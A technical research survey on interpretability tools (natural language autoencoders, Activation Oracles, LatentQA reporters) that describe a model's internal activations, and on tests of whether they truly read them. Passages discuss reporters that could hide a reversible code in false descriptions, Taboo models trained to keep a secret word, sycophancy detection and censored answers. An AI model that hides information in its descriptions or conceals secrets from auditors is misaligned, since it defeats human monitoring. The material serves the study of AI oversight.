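The two networks first train together on web text. Each passage has 48 tokens, cut into three equal parts. The strong model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the first two parts, the encoder compresses the activations over the middle part, and the decoder predicts the last part one token at a time:

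$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p_D\big(s_t\mid s_{<t},\,\mathcal E(a_{1:16})\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is a token of the last part and $\mathcal E(a_{1:16})$ is the encoder's output for the 16 middle tokens. The decoder never receives the first two parts, so it gets information about them only through the concepts. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts became inactive. Huang and colleagues added a loss term that pushes unused concepts towards the current activations, which kept over 90% of the concepts active.

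The target is the real continuation of the passage, which may differ from what the strong model would have written. This stage therefore rewards any information that helps predict web text, whether or not the strong model would have used it. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the strong model's predictions and got slightly worse results.

A second stage trains the decoder on what the strong model assumes about its users. It uses conversations in which the strong model has inferred an attribute of the user, such as marital status, and answers several questions consistently with that inference. The encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns to name the attribute from the encoded activations over the user's message. Huang and colleagues then tested the decoder on gender and age, which they had left out of this training. Once the encoder had trained on at least 36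 million tokens of web text, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA reporter that received the full activations. Results were poor when the encoder's concepts were replaced with a standard set that another network had learned by reconstructing activations. The restriction to 16 concepts reduced performance on some more complex tasks.

The restriction does not rule out text inversion. There are about $2^{196}$ ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, so the choice alone can carry about 196 bits per token. Identifying one token in Llama's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 takes only 17 bits, so the encoder could still pass on the words themselves.

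The design does let a person check an answer by looking up the concepts behind it. For example, when the strong model refused a harmful request, it cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. Huang and colleagues present this use as speculative. The concepts can also be hard to interpret. When a hidden system message implied that the user was a man, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

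### Turning an activation into text and back

All of these tasks need text or labels as a target. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses the activation itself. The reporter describes an activation $h$ in a text $z$, from which a second network, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild it. Training minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_h\,\mathbb E_{z\sim R(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

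Here $R(\cdot\mid h)$ is the reporter's distribution over descriptions and $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. All activations are first scaled to length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

Both networks start as copies of the strong model, with the reconstructor keeping only the layers up to the one that supplies the activations. An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the method begins with a *warm-start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts that stop at a random point and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Claude sees only the text, so its descriptions are guesses. The reporter learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor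 learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. After the warm-start, the reconstructions typically explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

After the warm-start, each training step has four parts:

1. The reporter writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each description, and a smaller error gives a higher reward.
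3. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely, with a penalty if the reporter moves too far from its warm-started version.
4. The reconstructor adjusts its own weights to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

The share of variance explained grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The descriptions also became more useful for answering questions with known answers, though some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

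### Why reconstruction does not require true descriptions

Suppose that an NLA reconstructs activations well. Now swap "Russian" and "Korean" in everything the reporter writes, and swap them back before the reconstructor reads it. The reconstructor produces exactly the same activations, but the descriptions are now false. The same is true of any reversible rewriting $\sigma$, since

$$\hat h\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\big)=\hat h(z)$$

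The reconstructor can learn to undo the rewriting, so the loss does not favor the true descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text can still be false.

The warm-start and the penalty for moving away from it keep the descriptions readable. In early runs without a warm-start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text sometimes became garbled even as the share of variance explained rose. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much the method depends on the warm-start by changing the descriptions that a Qwen2.5 7B reporter first learned. The method was somewhat robust to irrelevant statements. But when all the initial statements were implausible,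 the trained reporter still reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, which suggests that the reporter had not hidden much information in its choice of words. However, these tests cannot detect a code that changes the meaning of the descriptions. If "Korean" stood for "Russian" in every description, the French translation would be equally false but could still be enough to identify the activation.

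Reconstruction also rewards text inversion, because the input text largely determines the activation. Some descriptions quote the text word for word, though they are limited to under 500 tokens and many of the texts are too long to reproduce in full. *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) independently developed a similar method and found that the outputs were usually guesses about the text surrounding the activation.

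### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain *confabulations*, which are false claims about the input text. Given a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, a description may name a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims hurt it most, followed by false claims about a related subject, then unrelated false claims. Naming the wrong Joseon source can still help the reconstructor approximate the activation, so training can reinforce such errors.

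Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, also describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on wording whose content is false. Dingeto proposes training the strong model itself so that its activations are easier to decode. This could make the strong model worse at its main job.

The evidence on whether training makes confabulation worse is mixed. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the input text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the claims.

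The descriptions in the repeated runs nevertheless became more informative. Lek and colleagues gave a judge either a text's own description or the description of a closely related text with a different answer. Over the first few hundred updates, the advantage of the text's own description rose from about 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats. An informative description could still be false. One source text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart, and its description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name but offered three invented names.

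The rate of unsupported claims can differ from the rate of false reports about the activation because the judge compares each claim with the input text. A correct report of an unwritten plan, such as the plan to rhyme with "rabbit", would therefore count as unsupported.

Lek and colleagues also found that the reconstruction loss ignores some true information. The reconstructor outputs a single vector, so the best it can do is point towards the average of all the activations that could have produced a description. If $\mu(z)$ is that average, the lowest possible error is

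$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right average to zero. The lowest error is 2 with or without this description, so the reporter gains nothing from writing it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it recover the original. If the noisy vector lies halfway between right and up, for example, knowing that the original was horizontal helps a lot. The reward sums the reconstructor's performance across many noise levels. In the table, a claim is unsupported if the input text fails to support it or contradicts it.

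| Strong model | Unsupported claims: standard NLA | Unsupported claims: Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy: standard NLA | Classification accuracy: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims in all three models while classification accuracy stayed about the same, but most claims were still unsupported. The argument about reversible rewriting also applies here, because the new reconstructor could learn to undo a code.

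### Reading the difference between two models

A reporter can also receive the difference between the activations of two models that read the same text. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, the difference at token position $p$ of the text $x$ is

$$\Delta_p(x)=h_p(x;\theta_{\text{tuned}})-h_p(x;\theta_{\text{original}})$$

Anything that both models represent in the same way cancels out, including much of the information about the text. The remainder should mostly reflect what fine-tuning changed. This makes text inversion less useful, particularly if the text contains no information about the change.

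In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) first checked whether existing NLAs could describe the results of adding and subtracting activations. They combined activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the word's own position, the descriptions included the expected answer 80 to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The NLAs' descriptions of differences between Taboo models and their originals then included the secret word for most of the models. The best positions were often in the fixed text before the user's message. The activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor would not need to find a revealing prompt.

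They then trained the reporter on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word:

$$r=-2\big(1-\cos(\Delta,\hat\Delta)\big)+\alpha\,m$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the reconstructed difference, $m$ is 1 if the description contains the target word and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 1 in the selected runs. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The training data combined word analogies with six Taboo models. On seven Taboo models that the reporter had not seen in training, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

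A reporter could also earn the bonus by naming common nouns more often, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often the Qwen descriptions named other models' secret words. The rate was mostly below 2%. The bonus made terms that suggest concealment, such as "hint" and "secret", 9 percentage points less common in the Qwen descriptions, but more common in the Gemma ones. Rewarding a reporter for naming the secret can make it less likely to mention that the model is hiding something. The bonus also requires developers to already know the training models' secrets.

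Differences are also useful for broader changes. Karvonen and colleagues had already given them to Activation Oracles that had not been trained on differences, to find out what kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give. The oracles did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, a method designed for comparing models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a similar comparison with models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Activation Difference Lens averaged 3.55, an Activation Oracle 3.18, the original NLA 2.67 and an agent that could only question the models 1.80. Because of their training, the NLA descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and the agent that read them often mistook this for the main finding.

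The method needs an earlier model similar enough to the current one. An NLA for Qwen2.5 7B could not usefully reconstruct the activations of a version trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code. Subtraction also removes knowledge the two models share. If the SmartVault's predictor could already recognise camera tampering before its latest round of training, the difference between the old and new versions might contain no sign of the tampering, even though both represent it.

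## Tests of whether trained reporters use the activations

A reporter can do well on any of these training tasks and still answer a new question from its own knowledge or from text it recovers from the activations. Researchers test for both possibilities with controls that each remove one source of correct answers.

| Control | Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Another model gets the text and the question but no activations | If the reporter does better, that such a model could have answered from the text |
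| Reconstructed text | Another model answers from text recovered from the activations | If the reporter does better, that this recovered text explains its whole score |
| Facts only the strong model knows | The reporter answers questions about things it never learned | That its correct answers come from its own knowledge |
| Facts only the reporter knows | The reporter answers questions about things the strong model never learned | That its correct answers come from the strong model's knowledge |
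| Identical tokens, different states | The reporter reads the same words from two runs, or from two models | If its answers differ, that it only recovered those words |

The result of a text-only baseline depends on which model reads the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Qwen3-8B was better at naming a document's hidden attributes when given descriptions of its own activations, but that Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better from the document alone. The descriptions helped Qwen with something that a more capable model could infer from the text.

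Even with identical tokens, a test can be inconclusive, because the activation at each token also depends on earlier text. If the earlier text differs between two runs, a reporter could recover some of it from the activations and base its answer on that. Testers can rule this out by keeping all of the text the same and changing the strong model's weights.

### Questions that the text already answers

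Li and colleagues began with six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses or which company makes a product. Earlier researchers had used these sets to evaluate reporters. The strong model read a snippet of text about the subject. The trained reporter, a copy of the same model fine-tuned on LatentQA, received the activations from every token of the snippet. An untrained method called Patchscopes inserted one activation into an ordinary copy of the model. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

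| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trained reporter | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained patching | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Although the averages for Llama are equal, the trained reporter was better at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at naming a food's country of origin (0.45 against 0.58). The Llama average for untrained patching is also unstable. It rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same experiment one job at a time instead of spreading it over several processors.

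The trained reporter used the activations, since it had no other way to find out which country or athlete the question was about. But these questions did not require it to read anything missing from the text.

Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion could produce the same scores. They trained a separate Llama model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild the strong model's input from its activations. Given the activations from every token, this model rebuilt the text almost exactly, scoring 95 on BLEU, which measures overlap from 0 to 100. Given a single activation, it kept the sentence's structure but lost its details, for example changing a film's release date from May 2, 2003 to September 23. An ordinary Llama model that answered from the full reconstructions averaged 0.64, the same as the trained reporter. Text inversion could therefore account for the reporter's average score,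 though this does not show that the reporter worked that way.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) turns this two-step procedure into a method. One model converts the activation into text without seeing the question, and a different model answers the question from that text. When an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the text lacked the information or the answering model misread it. However, the first model learns to reproduce the input, so its training does not reward it for adding what the strong model knows about that input.

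In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations.

| Question about | Llama reporter | Ministral reporter |
|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Ministral knows most of these facts, as its text-only score shows, so it must have failed to identify the subject. For a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the country of origin. It did much better on questions like those in its training, such as how an assistant would express itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) later presented a single decoder that reads activations from several model families.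 The decoder's adapter was essential for recovering facts about a particular input.

### Invented people

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 fictional people, to separate the strong model's knowledge from the reporter's. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The strong model learned these facts from 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. It then read only "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the reporter had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for".

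The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the stereotypes a name suggests. The shuffled version has the same attributes assigned to other people, and in the fantasy version both the names and the attributes are invented. The percentages below are averages over the six attributes for Llama.

| Version | Example | Text only | Untrained patching | Trained reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
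| Original | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, zephyrball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Untrained patching seems to do best on the shuffled version, but it had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer of the receiving model, and its answer counted as correct if any attempt was right. When Li and colleagues gave a text-only model 32 attempts, it named the favourite sport 19% of the time, compared with 24% for patching, and the favourite board game 19% of the time, compared with 27%. Most of patching's apparent success came from repeated guessing among a few common sports and games.

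When the trained reporter read a strong model that had learned the shuffled facts, it named the country the model had learned in 3% of cases and the country that fitted the person's name in 94%. The question did not contain the name, so the reporter must have recovered it from the activations and then answered with its own stereotype instead of what the strong model had learned.

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they taught a reporter facts about fantasy people and had it read an ordinary Llama model that had never encountered those facts. A reporter that only passed on the Llama model's knowledge would have scored zero. This one gave answers it had learned itself and was 12% to 45% accurate, depending on the attribute. LatentQA training does nothing to discourage this, because the reporter starts as a copy of the model it reads and can rely on the same knowledge.

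The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The strong model had learned the facts, since it correctly completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" 50 to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. But a model that has read only a name may not yet have retrieved that person's favourite food. Li and colleagues checked this on a larger set of 200 fantasy people, with at most ten possible values per attribute. On people it had not seen, a linear probe on the activations was right about 25% of the time, and a reporter that had studied the other people's biographies was right about 24%. If an attribute had ten equally common values, guessing would be right 10% of the time. The activations therefore seem to have held little information that was easy to read. A reporter that had never seen the fantasy world would also have had to spell out words such as "Veloria" from an activation.

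### Activation Oracles on fine-tuned biographies

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with their Activation Oracles and got a better result. The original dataset was not public at the time, so they made their own, with 100 people and 500 texts about each, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B on it. Each oracle had trained only on activations from the original model. When given activations from the fine-tuned copy, it named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained model given the same activations. The figure was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, though the differences between its training mixtures were within the margin of error.

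This does not contradict the zeros, because Karvonen and colleagues used only the shuffled version. The closest comparison is the 4% that Li's trained reporter scored on its own shuffled version. Shuffling prevents an oracle from using stereotypes about names, but the answers are ordinary words such as "pizza" or "Italy", so an oracle can still do somewhat better than chance by naming popular foods and sports.

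Differences in training probably explain some of the remaining gap. Li and colleagues trained their reporter on LatentQA alone, without the two tasks that Karvonen and colleagues added. An Activation Oracle on Qwen3-8B also did poorly when trained only on the LatentQA questions. The evaluations differed too, since the oracles answered complete questions and the scoring accepted synonyms such as "hockey" for "ice hockey".

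A stricter test would also have the oracle read the activations of the original model, given the same name but never trained on the biographies. The oracle's accuracy on this model would show how well it can answer using only the name and popular answers. Comparing the oracle with an untrained model does not isolate the effect of the fine-tuned facts, because the untrained model may also be worse at understanding the task.

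It is also unclear how high the score could have been. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, which is close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not encode the facts robustly. Yet the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes/no questions than the fine-tuned models whose activations they read, so those activations contained information that the fine-tuned models did not use well.

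### The same words in different states

Jakkli and colleagues tested the released oracle for Qwen3 32B on tasks closer to what a safety team would want from it. In one task, the strong model worked on problems that were either complete or missing information it needed. One problem about a swimming pool gave either the pool's length and width or only its floor area. The researchers collected 54 short pieces of reasoning from 25 pairs of problems. Each piece, such as "No, because it's a", appeared in the reasoning for both versions of a problem and did not reveal which version the model was working on.

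The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems, and it never correctly named what was missing. Its verdicts varied between fragments but hardly ever between versions of the same fragment, so it was probably responding to the words. However, the sample is small, and several fragments came from the same problems. The test also does not establish that Qwen's activations encoded the fact that information was missing. If they did not, the oracle could not have read it from them.

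Another task was to detect *sycophancy*, which here meant changing an answer to agree with the user. Jakkli and colleagues chose ten prompts in which a hint about the user's preference made Qwen switch from answer A to answer B, and ten without the hint. Given activations from the whole response, the oracle told the two sets apart with an AUROC of 0.60. With ten prompts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.13, so the true figure could be anywhere from below chance to about 0.85. A linear probe reached 0.77, but the researchers evaluated it on its training data, which probably inflated the result.

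The researchers also took about 2,300 points where Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning and asked the oracle why. Roughly 10% of the answers were correct and specific. About 5% remained after the researchers excluded those that a language model could have produced using only the preceding text.

To see where the oracle's correct answers came from, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning but not the words whose activations the oracle received. One passage checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the words whose activations it received. In the 15 edited examples, every answer that changed correctly repeated a keyword from that position. The activations did affect the oracle's answers, but the oracle seems to have been recovering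 nearby text from them, which is called text inversion.

The oracle did better at detecting interference with the strong model. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector associated with pirates to Qwen's activations at increasing strengths. At a strength of 0.15, the vector barely changed the text, and the oracle detected a change that a language model reading only the text did not. The experiment tested only one concept, and an artificially added vector may be easier to detect than a thought of the model's own. The oracle also answered 66% of multiple-choice questions about why the reasoning changed direction correctly, compared with 47% for a model that read only the same few words. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

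Another experiment removed the activations. Qwen refuses to discuss some subjects that are censored in China, or gives false answers about them, and the researchers hoped the oracle would reveal the information Qwen withheld. On three such prompts, the oracle disclosed censored information more readily without activations than with them. It had inherited the information from Qwen, and its training seems to have weakened the tendency to censor it. Someone who saw only the version with activations might have concluded that the oracle was reading the information from Qwen's activations.

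### AObench and the effect of how testers ask

Bauer and colleagues presented their improved oracles with AObench, a set of tests designed to make text inversion less useful. It includes the tasks on sycophancy, missing information and changes of direction, along with Taboo and tests for vague or invented answers. In one test, the oracle receives activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and is scored on whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report a substantial improvement on this test and consider it a fairly clean check that an oracle reads more than the tokens, although an oracle could still pass by recovering the earlier text.

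They also argue that some of the poor results came from how researchers scored the answers. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions whatever the activations contain. On a sycophancy task, this tendency concealed information that the original oracle had picked up. Its answers were right only 50% of the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of response with an AUROC of 0.83.

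This criticism explains less than it seems to. Jakkli and colleagues had already reported their sycophancy result as an AUROC, so a habit of answering "No" could not have caused the low figure, though the small sample could have. For the missing-information task, they compared only the oracle's final verdicts, so a shift in its "Yes" and "No" scores could have gone unnoticed.

A reporter's score can also depend on how many activations it receives. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to change direction, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20, it matched an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the full text, and with 50 it did better. Evidence for a change of direction may be spread over many tokens, so a test that supplies only one activation can underestimate a reporter's ability.

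The wording of the question can have an even larger effect. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which an oracle had to report whether a model was recommending walking or driving. The activations included the words in which the model had already stated its recommendation, so this should have been easy. The activations stayed the same while the question changed:

| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
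|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

A tester who had used only the first question would have concluded that the oracle could not read the recommendation. The paper therefore argues that a negative result means little unless the same wording works when the answer is known to be present. Li and colleagues found that wording could also lead a reporter to a wrong answer. When they asked about a New Zealand coin and added that the official currency "must be" the shekel, the trained reporter agreed.

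In an early run, Bauer and colleagues tried a text-only model with the same training objective as the oracle, which makes it a harder baseline to beat than the ordinary model that Li and colleagues used. Bauer and colleagues write that if such a model matched the oracle on every task, oracles would still be useful for auditing other models and for finding out what a particular activation contains, but they would be no better than a text-based monitor at monitoring a model as it works.

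### Secrets that are not in the text

In the Taboo tests, where the secret word is only in the strong model's weights, there is a strict limit on how well an oracle can do without reading the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a version with 20 secret words, in which everything the oracle receives apart from the activations is identical for all 20. An oracle that ignored the activations would therefore have the same probability $p(w)$ of answering with word $w$, whichever model it was reading. Its average accuracy over the secret words $w_1,\dots,w_{20}$ could not exceed 5%:

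$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}p(w_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{20}$$

The same limit applies to an oracle that only recovers the prompt, provided all the models get the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle scored 21% on Taboo, well above this limit. Bauer and colleagues report 46.6% for single answers on a Taboo task, and 94.3% on the roughly one-fifth of cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* makes a similar argument for NLAs. When three Taboo models with the same base processed the same text, the same NLA gave three different answers, which text inversion cannot explain.

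These tests show that a reporter can find information that fine-tuning put into the weights. It is less clear that the strong model was *using* the secret word at the time. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that a linear probe could tell their Taboo models apart even when the models were answering unrelated requests, which they interpret as a persistent trace of the fine-tuning.

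The main experiment tested whether an oracle reads a secret-keeping model better after training on that model's activations. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy. For the models that cooperated with the guesser and had trained only on the word-guessing game Taboo, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret were right 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret were right only 35% of the time.

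A probe could still find the word "leaf" inside the oracle that failed to name it. The information was lost in the later layers, where the oracle turns what it has extracted from the activations into an answer. This probably happened because "leaf" was present in all of that oracle's training activations, whatever the correct answer was. A feature that never changes cannot help predict which answer is right, so the oracle lowered its training loss by learning to ignore it. A real hidden motive could cause the same problem if it were always active and no training question was about it.

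### Missing incentive or missing ability

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gives three reasons why a reporter might fail to report a piece of information. The activations may not contain it, training may not reward reporting it, or the reporter may not yet have learned to report it. The researchers tracked NLAs during training and found signs of all three.

The NLAs' scores for naming the techniques used in a mathematical problem and for dating a piece of prose rose early in training and later fell, even as reconstruction continued to improve. The NLAs had been able to report this information, so the decline suggests that training did not reward them for reporting it. Scores for naming Taboo words and artificially added concepts kept rising for most of training. The training objective rewarded this information, and the NLAs needed time to learn to report it.

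The strong model's activations may not contain information about what it would have done in other circumstances, since computing this would do little to help it answer the question it was given. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests this with an agent that reads a transcript and estimates the probability that a change to the prompt would have changed the model's behaviour. Some versions of the agent could also use an Activation Oracle or an NLA up to five times. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that these tools gave no advantage over the transcript alone.

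Few of the tests show whether a reporter that fails to report something lacks the incentive or the ability to do so. To show that it lacks the incentive, researchers need evidence that it could report the information, for instance because it did so earlier or because a similar reporter does. Showing that it lacks the ability requires evidence that the activations contain the information and that training rewarded the reporter for reporting it.

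| Result | Interpretation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oracles miss the secret word of the model they trained on | Missing incentive | Other oracles name it, and a probe finds it inside the oracle that fails |
| NLAs stop mentioning mathematical techniques | Missing incentive | They mentioned them earlier in training |
| Ministral cannot identify the subject from Llama's activations | Missing ability | A Llama reporter with the same training data can |
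| NLAs are slow to learn Taboo words | Missing ability at first | The same objective eventually teaches them |
| A reporter gives facts that only it knows | Probably missing incentive | Training never penalised this, but nothing shows that the reporter could have answered differently |
| Reporters score zero on fantasy people | Cannot tell | The activations may have contained little about the attributes |
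| The oracle gives the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases | Cannot tell | Qwen may not have noticed the missing information |
| The oracle scores 0.60 on sycophancy | Cannot tell | There were only 20 prompts |
| Text alone matches the reporter on factual questions | Cannot tell | The questions do not require anything beyond the text |

One way to separate the two is to train the reporter directly on the task it failed. Bauer and colleagues did this for a group of difficult questions about chains of thought. After this training, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never did significantly better. So on those tasks, oracles could learn to read what a simple probe can read once training rewarded it. Their failure to do better may reflect the limits of the oracles or of what the activations contain.

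Li and colleagues propose a test that does not require anyone to know what the activations contain. Researchers would choose inputs to which the strong model and the reporter give different answers, then check whether the reporter changes its answer when it receives the strong model's activations.

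## Reporters weaker than, or different from, the model they read

A weaker reporter has more to gain from the stronger model's states because it can work out less for itself, but it may also be less able to read them. Ministral failed to read Llama's activations, which shows that even a reporter of similar size can be limited by its ability to read another model's states. The invented losses below, in nats per yes/no question, show how incentive and ability can combine.

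| Reporter | Loss with the text | Loss with the text and the states | Most it can gain by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Moderately weak | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| As capable as the strong model | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The weakest and the most capable reporters gain equally little from reading the model's internal states, so a small gain can mean either that the reporter has little reason to read them or that it reads them badly.

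### Why another model's states are hard to read

Training shapes the strong model's activations to suit its own later layers. Unless developers also train for readability, as Dingeto proposes, nothing in the loss makes the activations easy for another model to use. Suppose that one layer computes a vector $h$ and the next layer starts by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

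$$(WA^{-1})(Ah)=Wh$$

The network could store $Ah$ instead of $h$, adjust the next layer to match and make exactly the same predictions. A reporter that had learned to read $h$ would then receive a scrambled vector. Real language models allow fewer such changes than this simple case, but separately trained models still have very different coordinates. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compares the activations of several models on the same text. Measured by dot products, the activations of Llama 3.1 8B were 96.6% similar to those of its close relative Llama 3 8B, but only 0.1% similar to those of Qwen3-8B, which also uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

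A simple map can undo much of this difference. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried features from one model to another with an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. They found that small and large models learn highly similar representation spaces. But the layers may not match one to one. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) presents a learned map between seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The map did worse on every retrieval measure when it had to predict each layer of one model from a single layer of the other. A reporter that receives only one of the strong model's layers may therefore miss information that its own equivalent layer would contain.

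A reporter smaller than the model it reads may also be unable to take in a whole activation. Llama 3.1 70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions per token, twice as many as the 8B version's, so a linear map from one of them to a single vector for the smaller model has to discard at least half of the dimensions. No map can give the reporter a concept the reporter lacks.

A reporter can shift the meaning of a direction even when it is larger than the model it reads. In *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language autoencoders* (2026), a reporter for Gemma 3 27B explained 45 directions from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B through a linear map. Its explanations were much closer to those of Qwen's own reporter for the same direction than to those for other directions. But it described a direction for food preparation as being about preparing mushrooms. Without Qwen's own reporter or an existing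 label, a reader would have had no reason to suspect the error.

### Which model best explains Llama 3.1 8B

The most detailed comparison of reporters is in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025 and revised in 2026. The researchers started with an interpretability procedure $T$ that answers a question $q$ about a model $M$. They then trained a reporter to reproduce the answers:

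$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E_q\big[\log p_R\big(T(M,q)\mid q\big)\big]$$

Here $p_R$ is the probability that the reporter assigns to the procedure's answer. They used three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a given direction in the model's activations?
- How does the output change if an activation from another input replaces the original one?
- How does the output change if part of the input is removed?

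For questions about directions, the researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, each active on only a few inputs. For example, a direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be labeled "city names". The reporter received the direction in place of a word and learned to write the label. Where the reporter's vectors did not match Llama's, they added a linear projection for each layer and trained it along with the reporter.

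They tested the reporters on features left out of training, on full activations, and on differences between the activations for two similar inputs. For the held-out features, a language model judged how closely each description matched the feature's label. Full activations have no labels, so a second model used each description to predict which tokens would match the activation most strongly, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and the true pattern. All scores below are multiplied by 100.

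| Reporter for Llama 3.1 8B | Held-out features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
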